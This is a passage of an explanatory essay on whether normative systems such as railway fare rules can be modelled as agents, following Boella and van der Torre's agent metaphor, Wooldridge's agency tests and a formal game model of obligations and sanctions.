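# Whether normative systems can be modelled as agents with goals and actions

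## What a normative system is and what it would take for one to be an agent

A normative system is a body of norms, such as a criminal code, a club's statutes or a railway's fare rules, together with the ways people make, apply and enforce them. A norm here is a standard of conduct that binds the members of a group. Lawyers and philosophers have long studied such systems. Computer scientists started studying them when they began to build software agents, which are programs that act with some independence, and found that agents that interact need rules too.

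People often talk as if normative systems had something like a mind. They say that the law wants drivers to slow down near schools, or that it does not recognise a certain marriage. From 2003 on, the computer scientists Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre argued that this way of talking can serve as a method for modelling a normative system as an agent, with obligations as its goals, classifications as its beliefs and sanctions as its actions. Some philosophers go further and hold that certain institutions really are agents. Their critics reply that only people act, or that a rule cannot want anything.

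A railway without ticket barriers illustrates the dispute. Anyone can board. On some days an inspector comes through the carriages and fines passengers without tickets, but on most days nobody comes. Real networks work in much this way. Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, warns passengers in *Ticket inspection! Here’s what you need to remember* that once inspectors board, they must show a valid ticket on the spot to avoid a fine.

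When an inspector fines a student for riding without a ticket, it is easy to say that the railway wanted the fare paid and that the railway imposed the fine. The disagreement is about what, if anything, "the railway" refers to here. Neither the wish nor the act is easy to attribute to a particular person. The inspector, who earns the same wage when everybody has paid, may not have wanted the fare paid. The manager who set the fare may have retired. The other passengers would probably like free riders to pay their share, but none of them asked for this fine. The inspector filled in the form, but the same form would have had no effect if another passenger had filled it in.

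### Three definitions

Scholars have used "normative system" for quite different things. In 1971, the Argentine philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin defined it as a set of sentences with at least one normative consequence. A set has a normative consequence if, together with the description of a case, it entails a solution, meaning a statement that some act is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) point out in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* that this departs from the common practice of defining the system as a set of norms. A sentence such as "a child is a person under fifteen" commands nothing, but it can belong to the set because solutions depend on it.

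This definition suits a lawyer who wants to know whether a code covers every case. In a 1999 lecture, Jorge Luis Rodríguez gave a simplified version of the resulting notion of a gap, as a case that the system correlates with no solution. If the fare rules cover only paper tickets, a passenger who bought a ticket on a phone that has since died may fall into a gap. But a system of this kind is a set of sentences, so nothing happens in it and it does not fine anyone. Bulygin himself discussed the 1971 model under the heading of static systems in *Algunas consideraciones sobre los sistemas jurídicos*.

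Andrew Jones and José Carmo proposed almost the opposite definition in 2001. Their normative systems are sets of agents, human or artificial, whose interactions one can usefully regard as governed by norms, where the norms allow for the possibility that actual behaviour falls short of the ideal. On this definition the railway's normative system consists of its passengers, inspectors, drivers and managers, and the student is part of it. Boella and colleagues object that this is too general, because a normative system does not contain the agents who are subject to it. The objection matters because Boella and van der Torre want to describe a fine as a move in a game between the system and the person under the obligation, and that description becomes awkward if one party is part of the other. Boella and van der Torre's *From the Theory of Mind to the Construction of Social Reality* (2005) adds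 that Jones and Carmo do not seem to require a normative system to be autonomous, or to have behaviour that arises from beliefs, desires and goals.

Their own proposal with Harko Verhagen separates the agents from the rules. It defines a normative *multiagent* system as a set of agents together with one or more normative systems. The norms are written down explicitly, and the agents can decide whether to follow them. The normative systems specify how, and how far, the agents may change the norms, so the railway's system includes both the fare rules and the rules for amending them. It also defines roles, such as legislator or policeman, which people fill.

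Boella and colleagues describe this arrangement from two perspectives. From the agents' perspective, people use the roles to create, maintain and enforce norms. From the system's perspective, the normative system uses the people in those roles to keep the whole in equilibrium. The second description already describes the system as an agent, so its fit with the definition is not evidence that normative systems are agents.

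Later definitions in computer science have moved in both directions. *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008) reports that a 2007 workshop agreed on a definition that lists mechanisms for representing, communicating, creating, modifying and enforcing norms and for detecting violations, among others. The new wording accompanied a shift towards what the paper calls an interactionist view, on which norms can emerge from the bottom up and blame or exclusion may replace formal sanctions. A carriage full of passengers glaring at a fare dodger would be an example, since it has norms but no official whose act anyone could credit to a system.

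*Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) contains a much simpler structure, a tuple (Q, δₙ, δᵤ, q₀). Q is a set of normative states and q₀ is the initial one. The function δₙ gives the joint actions that are disallowed for each combination of environment state and normative state. A joint action is what all the agents do together at one step. δᵤ updates the normative state as the environment changes. For the railway, one normative state might stand for "no earlier offence" and another for "one earlier offence", with stricter limits in the second. The tuple is a good specification of which behaviour is disallowed, but it has no component for beliefs or goals.

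Whether a normative system is an agent therefore depends on which of these objects is meant. A set of sentences is clearly not an agent. A population of agents contains agents, but that doesn't show whether the population as a whole is one. The interesting candidate is the body of norms together with the machinery for applying them, and legal systems show why one might treat the two as a single thing. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes a legal system as "not merely a collection of rules but a distributed reasoning system". Judges shaped by the system interpret its rules, and their decisions bind later judges.

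### Regulative, constitutive and procedural norms

Norms come in several kinds, and the agent model treats them differently. A regulative norm obliges, forbids or permits something. For example, the European Consumer Centre in Spain says that passengers without a valid ticket on Spanish trains must pay the fare plus a surcharge or get off. If the train is already moving, they must get off at the next stop.

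Such a norm serves a purpose only where people can break it. Boella and colleagues express this by calling norms soft constraints. A locked gate is a hard constraint because it stops the student from boarding, so there is nothing to punish. The example therefore needs a railway without barriers, where she can choose whether to pay and someone has to watch passengers and deal with those who have not paid.

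A constitutive norm has the form "X counts as Y in context C". The philosopher John Searle, who proposed this formula, holds that such rules create institutional facts, for instance that a certain piece of paper is a five-euro note. Railways often rely on such rules. Rome's transport operator, ATAC, lists the conditions for "travelling without a valid ticket" in *Beware of fraudulent payment request emails*, and several apply to passengers who have one. For the purposes of the fine, a passenger who failed to validate his ticket correctly counts as having no valid ticket, and so does the holder of a personal pass who never filled in his details, even if he has paid for the whole month.

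Boella and van der Torre's *Attributing mental attitudes to social entities* (2004) treats these classifications as the system's beliefs and regulative norms as its goals, a pairing stated in its subtitle. The idea is that a goal can't be applied without beliefs about the state of the world. For example, a requirement that everyone hold a valid ticket can't be applied until something defines what a valid ticket is.

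Procedural norms tell officials how to apply, enforce or change other norms. For example, under the rules of the Latvian passenger railway Vivi (2025), if a passenger without a ticket refuses to pay the penalty, the inspector may ask her to leave voluntarily at the next stop. If she refuses, the inspector may call the police, who can force her off. A child under fifteen may be put off only if someone takes the child to the nearest police station. One could analyse these rules further into permissions and counts-as rules, so treating them as a separate category is a convenience. The category is still useful because procedural norms determine whose conduct could be described as the railway's. If another traveller pushed her onto the platform, the push would not be the railway's act.

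### Rules, players and organisations

"The railway" might also mean the company, and companies look like much better candidates for agency than rulebooks do. In *Economic Performance through Time*, the economic historian Douglass North (1993) compares institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to its players. Institutions are the constraints that people devise to structure their dealings, from constitutions and laws to conventions and codes of conduct. Organisations are groups of individuals with a common purpose, such as political parties, firms, trade unions, churches and universities. The rules shape which organisations form, and North remarks that piratical organisations will come into existence where the framework rewards piracy.

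Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions?*, argues that this division between rules and players is not sharp. If it were, the agent model would look like a mistake, because it would give a player's aims to the rules of the game. He defines institutions as "systems of established and prevalent social rules that structure social interactions". A firm cannot operate without rules about who belongs to it, who is in charge and who answers to whom, so a firm is itself a special kind of institution. North essentially accepted this in letters to Hodgson in 2002. He explained that he treated organisations as players to analyse a whole economy and did not mean to define them that way.

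Hodgson thinks it is important to distinguish an abstraction from a definition. A mathematician calculating a satellite's path may treat the satellite as a single particle, ignoring its parts and rotation, without concluding that it is one. Likewise, one may treat an organisation as a single actor if it has procedures for reaching decisions and acting on them, as long as one remembers the internal conflicts this leaves out.

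Hodgson's reply means that we cannot reject the agent model just by showing that a normative system consists of rules. But it gives the model only limited support, because language is also an institution and has no procedure for deciding anything. The railway's normative system falls somewhere between language and a single organisation. At Vivi the inspector asks and the police compel, so two organisations with separate chains of command apply the same body of rules. A national legal system involves many more organisations. Economists have not settled where to draw these lines either, and Wallis (2019), in *Why a Theory of Institutions cannot include both Rules and Norms*, calls the definition of institutions an unsettled area of the field.

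### What agency would require

Boella and van der Torre use "agent" for an entity whose behaviour people explain in terms of beliefs, desires and goals. A belief represents how things are and guides what its holder does. A desire is a preference for some outcome, though its holder may never act on it, perhaps because it conflicts with another desire. A goal is a state of affairs that a system acts to bring about, adjusting its behaviour as needed. An action is something an agent does in pursuit of a goal. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge uses a notion of agent that relies less on mental states and combines autonomy with reactivity, initiative and social ability.

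Goals are easy to confuse with functions. A function is an effect that a thing was made to produce, or that explains why it persists, whether or not the thing pursues it. Fines, for example, have the function of deterring fare dodgers. If fare dodging doubles and inspections continue exactly as before, there is little reason to think the system of fines and inspections also has a goal. If the rules require more inspections when dodging rises, and inspections do increase, the system as a whole is adjusting its behaviour to reach a result, which is some reason to say it has a goal. A sceptic can still say that the goal belongs to the managers who read the figures.

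The student can predict the fine without caring who is right, by supposing that the railway wants fares paid and takes an unstamped ticket for no ticket. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named this strategy the intentional stance. Someone who adopts it treats a thing as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act accordingly. Boella and van der Torre borrow the idea. They write that, for explaining behaviour, it does not matter whether the thing really has the attitudes ascribed to it, and that people talk in the same way about an affectionate cat or an unwilling screw. So successful prediction cannot by itself show that a normative system is an agent.

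Whether it is useful to model a normative system as an agent is a separate question from whether any such system really is one, and from whether the idea confuses rules with persons. Boella and van der Torre consider the model useful, but they call social entities agents only "metaphorically" and grant that these entities act solely through members and representatives. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, treats some organised groups as real, non-human agents with goals. He developed this view with Philip Pettit, partly from the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on connected questions can produce inconsistent answers. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig replies that only people act, and that an institution's act is some person's act done with the authority of others. The legal theorist Neil MacCormick held that law is not the kind of thing that can make claims, although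 the people who speak for it can.

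## The argument that a normative system meets the tests of agency

Boella and van der Torre, in *Policy Management for Virtual Communities of Agents*, credit earlier work by Boella and Lesmo with the conclusion that a modeller must treat sanctions as actions of the normative system. On this view, the system is an agent that decides whether behaviour counts as a violation and deserves a sanction. On a railway without barriers, for example, most free riders never pay a fine. An inspector has to board, notice the missing ticket, reject the excuse and fill in the form, and the process can stop at any of these points. The simplest model, which makes the fine an automatic consequence of riding without a ticket, doesn't fit this case.

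Boella and van der Torre's *Attributing mental attitudes to normative systems* (2003) took up this idea in two pages. By 2007 the idea had become a whole approach, which treats a person and a normative system as players in a game with each other. Their *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2007) explained the reasons for this approach.

Someone must impose a fine, but that might be the inspector alone, so showing that the system itself acts requires a test for agency. Wooldridge's notion of an agent supplies one. In 1995 he and Nicholas Jennings called a system an agent, in a deliberately weak sense, if it is autonomous, socially able, reactive and proactive. An autonomous system operates without direct intervention by people or others and has some control over its own actions. A socially able system interacts with other agents. A reactive system perceives its environment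 and responds to changes in good time, and a proactive one also takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal.

Measured against this definition, the case for the normative system runs as follows:

1. Whatever is autonomous, socially able, reactive and proactive is an agent.
2. A normative system decides what counts as a violation, so it is autonomous.
3. It influences the agents subject to it, and they can change it, so it is socially able.
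4. It responds to what it observes, so it is reactive.
5. It sanctions offenders without their asking, so it is proactive.
6. A normative system is therefore an agent.

This argument is attractive because it depends only on how a railway behaves, not on whether it can believe or want anything. It also does not count a rulebook on its own as an agent.

### Whose autonomy it is

Boella and van der Torre describe both recognising a violation and sanctioning it as "autonomous decisions of the normative system", which acts through its representatives. The system may fail to recognise a violation, or recognise it and leave it unpunished. The student cannot force either decision, so the system is autonomous from her.

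It is harder to show that the system is autonomous from its own officials. Suppose the student's phone has died and she says her ticket was on it. If the inspector is free to accept or reject the excuse, the decision seems to be his. If the rules leave him no discretion, he only applies them, and nobody seems to decide anything when he writes out the fine.

A defender of the argument can point to appeals. The student writes to the railway, and a clerk cancels the fine. The railway then treats her as having committed no violation, although the inspector sincerely decided that she had. A procedure linking the two officials' decisions produced this result, which might well have been the same with a different inspector and clerk. This makes some sense of the claim that the system decided, but it shows only that the system does not depend on any one official. If all of them stayed at home, it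 would decide nothing. The defender can answer that a person whose neurons stopped firing would decide nothing either, and nobody treats neurons as outside intervention.

That answer works only if officials are parts of the system, as neurons are parts of a person, and Boella and van der Torre's papers support different conclusions about whether they are. *Policy Management* still uses Jones and Carmo's definition of a normative system as a set of agents, and adds that the system consists of several authorities, so inspectors are parts of it. Boella and van der Torre, writing with Verhagen, later objected to that definition on the ground that a normative system does not contain the agents who are subject to it. But inspectors are subject to rules too, and in *Policy Management* a higher authority can punish a local one. By the later standard, the inspector is outside the system, and his decision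 to write the fine is the kind of human intervention that Wooldridge and Jennings exclude.

One solution is to separate the role from the person who fills it. According to Boella and van der Torre, an organisation defines its roles by attributing attitudes to them. A role's responsibilities are its goals and its expertise is its beliefs, and whoever plays the role has to act as if he had both. This explains how an inspector who doesn't care about fares can still enforce them. It is less helpful in explaining autonomy, because only the person filling the role can walk through a carriage.

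### Thermostats and speed cameras

The claim about social ability is easy to support if mutual influence is enough. A normative system influences people by attaching sanctions to what they do, and people can influence it through contracts. *Contracts in Multiagent Systems* (Boella and van der Torre) models contracts as legal institutions that let agents change the rules of an organisation. Breaking a rule can also help to change it. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture that sorts disobedience by type. It sanctions one type but also records it as a signal for reform, while trolls are sanctioned and have no part in the reform process.

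But mutual influence is an easy test to meet. A footpath across a lawn meets it, because the path influences where people walk and their walking changes the path. Wooldridge and Jennings had communication in mind, and a normative system meets that test much better than a footpath does, because the student can give the appeals office her reasons and get a reply that depends on them.

Reactivity is the easiest test to meet. *Policy Management* models each authority as able to observe only certain facts, and its view of everything else stays the same. If no inspector boards the train, the railway acts as though the student had paid. A thermostat is reactive in the same limited way, because it responds to the temperature at its sensor but not to the cold corner by the window.

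The claim about proactiveness is the weakest. A fine is a response to an offence, even though the offender didn't ask for it, so it is a second example of reactivity. Better evidence would be something the railway does before anyone offends, such as moving inspectors to lines where free riding is common or rewriting a rule that passengers keep misunderstanding. Boella and van der Torre's *Structuring Organizations by Means of Roles Using the Agent Metaphor* allows for this with "creation actions", by which a social entity changes its own beliefs, desires and goals. A railway that revises its rules and patrols based on their results could pass the test of proactiveness.

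A speed camera measures a car's speed, classifies anything over a set limit as a violation, records the number plate and starts a process that ends in a fine. It does this without any driver asking, and drivers brake when they see it. If the tests in the list above are read loosely, the camera passes almost all of them. A thermostat passes fewer, mainly because it has nobody to interact with. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham argued similarly that we can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current when it believes we want it to, but that this description gains us nothing because we already understand the mechanism.

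Wooldridge and Jennings might not object to counting the speed camera as an agent, since they suggested that one could think of an agent as a kind of UNIX-like software process. But if speed cameras are agents, we learn very little about a legal system by calling it an agent. In particular, the label gives us no reason to think that the system's obligations are goals.

The defender can tighten the conditions so that the camera no longer meets them. Suppose an ambulance passes at ninety on its way to an accident. The camera flashes, but no fine arrives because an official has read the file and seen that an exemption applies. Here the legal system does something the camera can't, but it does so through an official's judgement, and the doubt about autonomy was whether such judgements belong to the system at all. The most serious problem with treating the four conditions as proof of agency is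 that the camera also meets them on a loose reading, while on a strict reading the system meets them mostly through its officials' judgement.

### Other reasons for attributing goals

Boella and van der Torre also give reasons for the agent model that don't depend on the four conditions. Their 2005 paper starts from what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to understand other people by attributing beliefs and goals to them. They argue that people reuse this ability to build a world of courts and money, and need no further basic ability to do so. They draw on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who argued that metaphor is a way of thinking as well as a way of talking. For example, people have no direct bodily experience of time, so they reason about it in terms of space. They have no bodily experience of a legal system either, but they can reason about it as if it were a person, which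 is a familiar model with enough structure to be informative.

*Policy Management* adds a strict rule of evidence to Dennett's intentional stance, the method used to attribute goals. Boella and van der Torre write that since nobody can prove that an authority has a certain goal, the only clue is whether it imposes sanctions. This makes the attribution testable. If inspectors never fined anyone, there would be no reason to say that the railway wanted fares paid, even if notices on the platform demanded payment. By the same test, a prohibition that no court has applied for fifty years is no longer a goal of the legal system, although it is still in the code.

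Still, Dennett described another way to predict what a thing will do, the design stance, in which one expects it to do what it was designed to do, as one expects an alarm clock to ring at the hour it is set for. This is enough for an ordinary missing ticket, since the student can read the rules and ask her friends how often inspectors come. The intentional stance is more useful when the rules don't cover a case, as they may not for the ticket on the dead phone. The student can then ask what the railway wants. Presumably it wants fares, so a bank statement showing that she bought the ticket should count in her favour.

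Boella and van der Torre take the idea of a game from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described how a person choosing what to do pictures how others are likely to react and what those reactions would mean for her. In their version, the normative system is the other player. Suppose a ticket costs 3 euros, the fine is 60 euros and inspectors check one ride in thirty. The expected fine is 2 euros, less than the ticket price, so a purely selfish student rides without paying.

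In this calculation, though, the railway is only a fixed risk, like the chance of rain, and not a real opponent. It starts to look like a player if it reacts to what passengers do as a group. If free riding spreads and the railway doubles its inspections to one ride in fifteen, the expected fine rises to 4 euros and buying a ticket becomes cheaper. Goffman's picture therefore fits the railway's dealings with its passengers as a group better than its dealings with one student on a single trip.

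To explain where the system's goals come from, Boella and van der Torre draw on the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, who defined a social order as a pattern of interactions, among agents who get in each other's way, that allows the interests of some agent to be satisfied. For example, people who share an interest in avoiding accidents delegate it to the normative system, and Boella and van der Torre say this is why people attribute it to the system as a goal. Maintaining the order also takes what Castelfranchi called "an incessant local (micro) activity", which restores regular behaviour when people depart from it. People therefore attribute enforcement to the system too, which is a more substantial form of initiative than issuing an unrequested fine.

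But a thing does not acquire a goal just because someone assigns it one. A cyclist relies on a lock to keep her bicycle safe, and the lock has no goals. If the railway differs from the lock, it must be because of the incessant activity, which officials carry out. Boella and van der Torre also say that all *or some* of the agents assign the goal, and the student may be among those who never did.

They also cite the philosopher Raimo Tuomela, who held that one can ascribe goals, beliefs and actions to collectives because collectives resemble persons. Tuomela argued that the three are linked about as closely in a group as in an individual, which supports ascribing them together. But he called the ascription of beliefs to groups somewhat metaphorical, and groups are only part of what Boella and van der Torre want to cover. The student, for example, got on a train without joining the railway's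 normative system.

### One entity in place of many officials

The most practical reason for the model is that it saves effort. A railway may employ hundreds of inspectors, along with clerks, managers and lawyers. A passenger can predict what the railway will do much more easily than what each of these people will do.

Software designers have the same problem. They routinely build objects out of smaller objects and ignore the parts when they don't matter, but they don't usually build agents out of smaller agents. Boella and van der Torre propose treating an organisation, its departments and its roles all as agents. In their example, a firm has a direction area, made up of a chief executive and a board, and a production area with two units of workers. A designer can then write that the production area believes the inventory is finished, without having to identify a worker who believes it.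 Roles are not divided further, and are played by people or programs.

The model also fits how organisations survive changes to their posts and staff. A firm can abolish the post of chief executive and carry on, but the post makes no sense without the firm. If half the inspectors have left since last year, that hardly matters to the student as long as the railway still treats a missing ticket the same way.

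But treating a system as one entity can hide a conflict, as Hodgson warned. *Policy Management* gives the example of a virtual community whose members share their computers. The community requires a provider to open its server to every member, but the provider suspects from past experience that one member could damage the server. If it shuts that member out, the community may punish it, perhaps by excluding it for a time. The provider may well prefer exclusion to a broken server. A model that treated the whole community as a single agent that wants members to have access would then wrongly predict access. Boella and van der Torre therefore model the provider and the community's authority as two agents, with the second monitoring the first.

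An inspector who lets his friends off has to be treated the same way, so the railway is one agent for the student's purposes and at least two for an auditor's. It is quite normal for an abstraction to vary with its purpose, but if normative systems were literally agents, the number of agents on a railway should not depend on the purpose of the analysis.

### From a metaphor to a conclusion

Boella and van der Torre acknowledge the limits of the model. In *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, they call the metaphor their methodology. In the 2005 paper, they say the analogy has a gap because social entities act only through people, and they add that such entities exist only because others attribute attitudes to them. In the formal model, every agent is either real (RA) or socially constructed (SA), and a socially constructed agent *b* exists only if at least one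 real agent *a* has *b* in its picture of the world. The railway, for example, would disappear from the model if everyone stopped thinking of it as an agent, though the people would remain.

*Structuring Organizations* states more bluntly that socially constructed agents "do not exist in the usual sense of the term". Once the design is finished, there are only people and programs, which behave as if they all attributed the same attitudes to the organisation. Boella and van der Torre quote the software researcher Eric Yu, who held that it is the modeller who attributes intentionality. What a designer treats as an agent may end up as software with no explicit goals.

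These concessions are a problem for the four-condition argument. If a system can act only through people, it does not operate without direct human intervention, unless those people are parts of it. The argument may also be circular. *Structuring Organizations* lists "an autonomous and proactive behavior" among the things one attributes to a social entity to explain what it does, and a modeller who has attributed autonomy and initiative to a system can't then report them as findings.

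It is less of a problem that normative systems exist only by attribution. Money does too, and it still pays the rent. Boella and van der Torre use Searle's account of money to argue for socially constructed agents in four steps:

1. People can attribute attitudes and autonomous behaviour to other agents, whether or not those agents really have any attitudes.
2. Communities create institutions by collectively giving things a new status, as when a piece of paper becomes money.
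3. If the new status consists of attitudes and autonomous behaviour, people are describing the new entity as an agent.
4. Such an agent can create further agents in the same way, as a firm creates its departments and posts.

This is a plausible account of how people describe institutions, but it does not show that institutions have the properties people attribute to them. Collective acceptance can turn paper into money because being money largely consists in being accepted as money. It can also make a railway a legal person that owns trains and owes wages. But it can't make anything proactive. A boulder would not begin to act because a whole village agreed that it took the initiative. Likewise, whether a railway changes its patrols when free riding increases depends on what happens on the railway, not on how people agree to describe it.

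Dennett's own philosophy offers a way round this problem. He held that being a true believer is just being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. If he is right, describing a normative system as an agent is more than a metaphor when the description predicts well enough. Boella and van der Torre don't go that far, and doing so would mean accepting a very broad notion of belief, since Dennett was willing to count even a thermostat as a very simple believer. Philosophers who think that a belief must be an inner state with a certain function would reject the argument. They would ask what in the railway performs that function, and whether, say, a database of unpaid fines could qualify.

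The four conditions work better as a test of whether the metaphor fits. A language fails the first condition, so there is little point in modelling it as an agent. A railway with inspectors, records, appeals and patrols that change with the figures is a much better candidate. Showing that such a system is literally an agent would require a different argument. That argument would have to start with a particular system's procedures and find decisions that its officials' individual attitudes could not explain.

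## A formal model in which obligations are the system's goals

Describing a railway as an agent helps a passenger or a software designer only if it lets them predict what the railway will do. Boella and van der Torre therefore turned their metaphor into a formal model. In it, a student deciding whether to buy a ticket first works out how the railway would respond to each choice, a method computer scientists call recursive modelling. The model consists of if-then rules and a ranking of what each player minds most, without probabilities or sums of money.

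### Rules, decisions and motivations

The model starts with a set X of propositional variables, which are statements that can be true or false. The railway example uses three: *buy* (the student buys a ticket), *violation* (the railway treats her as having broken the rule) and *fine* (the railway fines her). A literal is a variable or its negation, such as *buy* or ¬*buy* ("not *buy*").

A rule has the form l₁ ∧ … ∧ lₖ → l, where ∧ means "and". The literals on the left are conditions, and the literal on the right follows when they all hold. A rule without conditions has ⊤ on the left, which is always true. If the railway has the goal ⊤ → *buy*, it wants the student to buy in all circumstances.

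If E is a set of rules and S is a set of literals, out(E, S) contains everything one can derive from S by applying the rules repeatedly. Boella and van der Torre's *Contracts in Multiagent Systems* defines it in steps. The starting set, out₀(E, S), is S itself. Each step adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are already in the set, and out(E, S) combines the results of all the steps. Suppose the rules are ¬*stamped* → ¬*valid* and ¬*valid* → *dodger*, and S contains only ¬*stamped*. The first step adds ¬*valid*, the second adds *dodger*, and later steps add nothing. The rules apply only from conditions to conclusions, so one cannot infer *stamped* from *valid*.

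The variables that an agent controls directly are its decision variables. The student controls *buy*, and the railway controls *violation* and *fine*. The remaining variables, such as whether the ticket machine works, are parameters. An agent's decision assigns a value to each of its decision variables. The student is agent *a*, and the railway, as the normative system, is agent *n*. Their decisions are δₐ and δₙ, and δ is the two together.

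Every agent also has beliefs B, desires D and goals G. Boella and van der Torre write all three as rules because people mostly believe and want things conditionally. The railway, for example, wants a fine if there is a violation, not a fine for everybody. The function AD assigns each agent its attitudes and decision variables, and the function MD gives the rule that each attitude expresses. Keeping attitudes separate from rules allows the student and the railway to share a rule, such as ⊤ → ¬*fine*, but care about it to different degrees.

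Desires and goals together form the set M of motivations. Boella and van der Torre define the motivations that a pair of decisions leaves unfulfilled, from the student's point of view, as follows:

U(δ, a) = {m ∈ M | MD(m) = l₁ ∧ … ∧ lₖ → l, {l₁, …, lₖ} ⊆ out(Bₐ, δ) and l ∉ out(Bₐ, δ)}

A motivation is unfulfilled when all its conditions follow from the decisions and the student's beliefs but its conclusion doesn't. A day without violations therefore doesn't leave the goal of fining violators unfulfilled. For the railway, the definition replaces out(Bₐ, δ) with out(Bₙ, δₙ ∪ out(Bₐ, δₐ)), which combines the railway's decision with the consequences of the student's. Only consequences that the railway can observe count.

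Finally, each agent has a priority ordering ≥ over sets of motivations. U ≥ₐ U′ means that leaving U unfulfilled is at least as bad for *a* as leaving U′ unfulfilled. The ordering covers sets because leaving two minor motivations unfulfilled can be worse than leaving one major motivation unfulfilled. It must respect inclusion, so leaving an additional motivation unfulfilled never improves an outcome. It needn't compare every pair of sets. A decision is optimal if no alternative leaves a strictly less bad set of motivations unfulfilled.

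### The definition of an obligation

Boella and van der Torre write Oₐₙ(x, s | c) when the system *n* obliges agent *a* to do x in context c, with s as the sanction. Their 2005 definition has three parts:

1. If *n* believes that c holds, it wants x and wants *a* to decide on x.
2. If *n* believes that c holds and x does not, it has the goal of treating ¬x as a violation and of sanctioning *a* with s.
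3. *a* desires to avoid the sanction.

The version in *Contracts in Multiagent Systems* has six clauses. It separates recognising a violation from sanctioning it, and it gives the system two added desires: that there be no violations and that the system not have to sanction anyone.

An obligation would not work without the desire not to sanction. Suppose the railway had no such desire and the student bought a ticket. Whether the railway fined her or not, none of its motivations would be unfulfilled. Both responses would be optimal, so she couldn't rely on a ticket to protect her from a fine.

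The third part of the definition is more doubtful. If the student's parents pay all her fines and she doesn't mind being fined, the definition implies she has no obligation to buy a ticket. Most lawyers would say she has the same obligation as everyone else. Boella and van der Torre grant that people also follow norms for other reasons, and they include sanctions to deal with the worst cases. It would be more natural to treat the desire to avoid the sanction as a condition for an obligation to be effective than for it to exist.

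Boella and van der Torre's *Policy Management* gives another version of the definition, which states when an agent *believes* that it has an obligation. Each clause about the system describes what the agent thinks the system wants, so the whole game represents the student's beliefs. If she is wrong about the railway's goals or about what its inspectors can see, the model predicts what she will do but not what will happen to her.

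### Constitutive norms as beliefs

Boella and van der Torre write constitutive norms as the system's belief rules. They define p as counting as q in context C for a system *n* if and only if *n* believes that p and C together have q as a consequence. For example, "On regional trains, an unstamped ticket counts as invalid" becomes the rule *regional* ∧ ¬*stamped* → ¬*valid*.

One reason for this choice is that it gives both kinds of norm the same form, so the conclusion of a belief rule can serve directly as the condition of a goal. The other is that the classification saves work when the law changes. Boella and van der Torre give the example of a society that wants to keep people out of fenced fields. It could forbid entering fenced fields, or it could hold that a fenced field counts as property and forbid entering property. The two codes produce the same violations. If the society later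 decides that inherited fields are property too, it only has to add one belief to the second code, while the first requires a new prohibition with its own goals about violations and sanctions.

A legal category also allows finer distinctions. If the society wants to open riverside fields to walkers, it can stop counting the fields as property, or it can keep them as property and permit people to cross them. A code with rules only about fences can't express this difference.

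The comparison with human beliefs isn't exact. The railway can't be mistaken about whether unstamped tickets are invalid in the way a person can be mistaken about whether a dropped glass will break, because its own classification makes the tickets invalid. It can still be wrong about ordinary facts, such as whether the student was on the train. Boella and van der Torre account for this difference by treating validity, property and the like as institutional facts, which exist only among the system's beliefs. They also point out that a person's beliefs are usually private, while norms have to be public to produce a social order.

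Because out(E, S) always includes its starting set S, every fact would count as itself, and a fence would be a legal category as well as a physical object. *Constitutive Norms* therefore drops the identity rule, so the output contains only what the rules add.

### The railway game

Suppose an inspector travels on every train and the railway has three goals:

- ⊤ → *buy*: the student buys a ticket.
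- ¬*buy* → *violation*: if she doesn't buy, that counts as a violation.
- *violation* → *fine*: if there is a violation, she gets a fine.

It also has a weaker desire not to fine, ⊤ → ¬*fine*, perhaps because fines take up staff time. The student wants not to buy, ⊤ → ¬*buy*, and wants more strongly not to be fined, ⊤ → ¬*fine*. *Policy Management* works through a game with almost the same structure.

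The student has two options and the railway has four, which makes eight pairs of decisions.

| Student | Railway | What the railway leaves unfulfilled | What the student leaves unfulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| buys | no violation, no fine | nothing | not buying |
| buys | no violation, fine | not fining | not buying; no fine |
| buys | violation, no fine | if violation, then fine | not buying |
| buys | violation, fine | not fining | not buying; no fine |
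| doesn't buy | no violation, no fine | buy; if not-buy, then violation | nothing |
| doesn't buy | no violation, fine | buy; if not-buy, then violation; not fining | no fine |
| doesn't buy | violation, no fine | buy; if violation, then fine | nothing |
| doesn't buy | violation, fine | buy; not fining | no fine |

If the student buys, the railway does best by leaving her alone, since this fulfils all its motivations. If she doesn't, its goal that she buys is unfulfilled whatever it does next. Recognising the violation and fining her also leaves its desire not to fine unfulfilled, but every other response leaves a second goal unfulfilled. In *Policy Management*, agents compare their unfulfilled goals first and use desires only to break ties, so the railway fines her.

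The student can now compare paying the fare with being fined for not buying a ticket. She minds the fine more, so she buys the ticket. She would most like to ride free without being fined, and two rows of the table give her that, but the railway wouldn't choose either of them.

The railway's goal that she buys plays no part in this result. Whether that goal is satisfied depends only on whether she buys, so it never favours one response over another, and the railway would still fine her if it lacked that goal. Somebody who observed only the fines couldn't tell whether the railway wanted people to buy tickets or just wanted to punish those who hadn't. This is a problem for Boella and van der Torre's rule that sanctions are the only clue to an authority's goals, because in this game sanctions are a clue only to its goals about enforcement.

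Whether the railway fines the student depends on how it ranks its motivations. In *Contracts in Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre assume that punishing violations is worthwhile. If we drop this assumption and rank goals and desires together, the railway can be lenient in two ways. Suppose it has goals to recognise violations and to punish them, but minds fining the student more than leaving either goal unfulfilled. If it would rather leave a violation unpunished than fail to recognise one, it records the violation but doesn't fine her. If it has the opposite preference, it doesn't treat her behaviour as a violation. Either way, a student who expects leniency will ride without a ticket.

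A permission not to do x is an exception to an obligation to do x. Boella and van der Torre also define it through a goal, that of not counting ¬x as a violation in some context. Suppose the railway has such a goal for days when the ticket machine is broken, and this goal outranks its usual goal of treating free riders as violators. On those days its best response to a passenger without a ticket is to do nothing.

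### A small fine and an unseen violation

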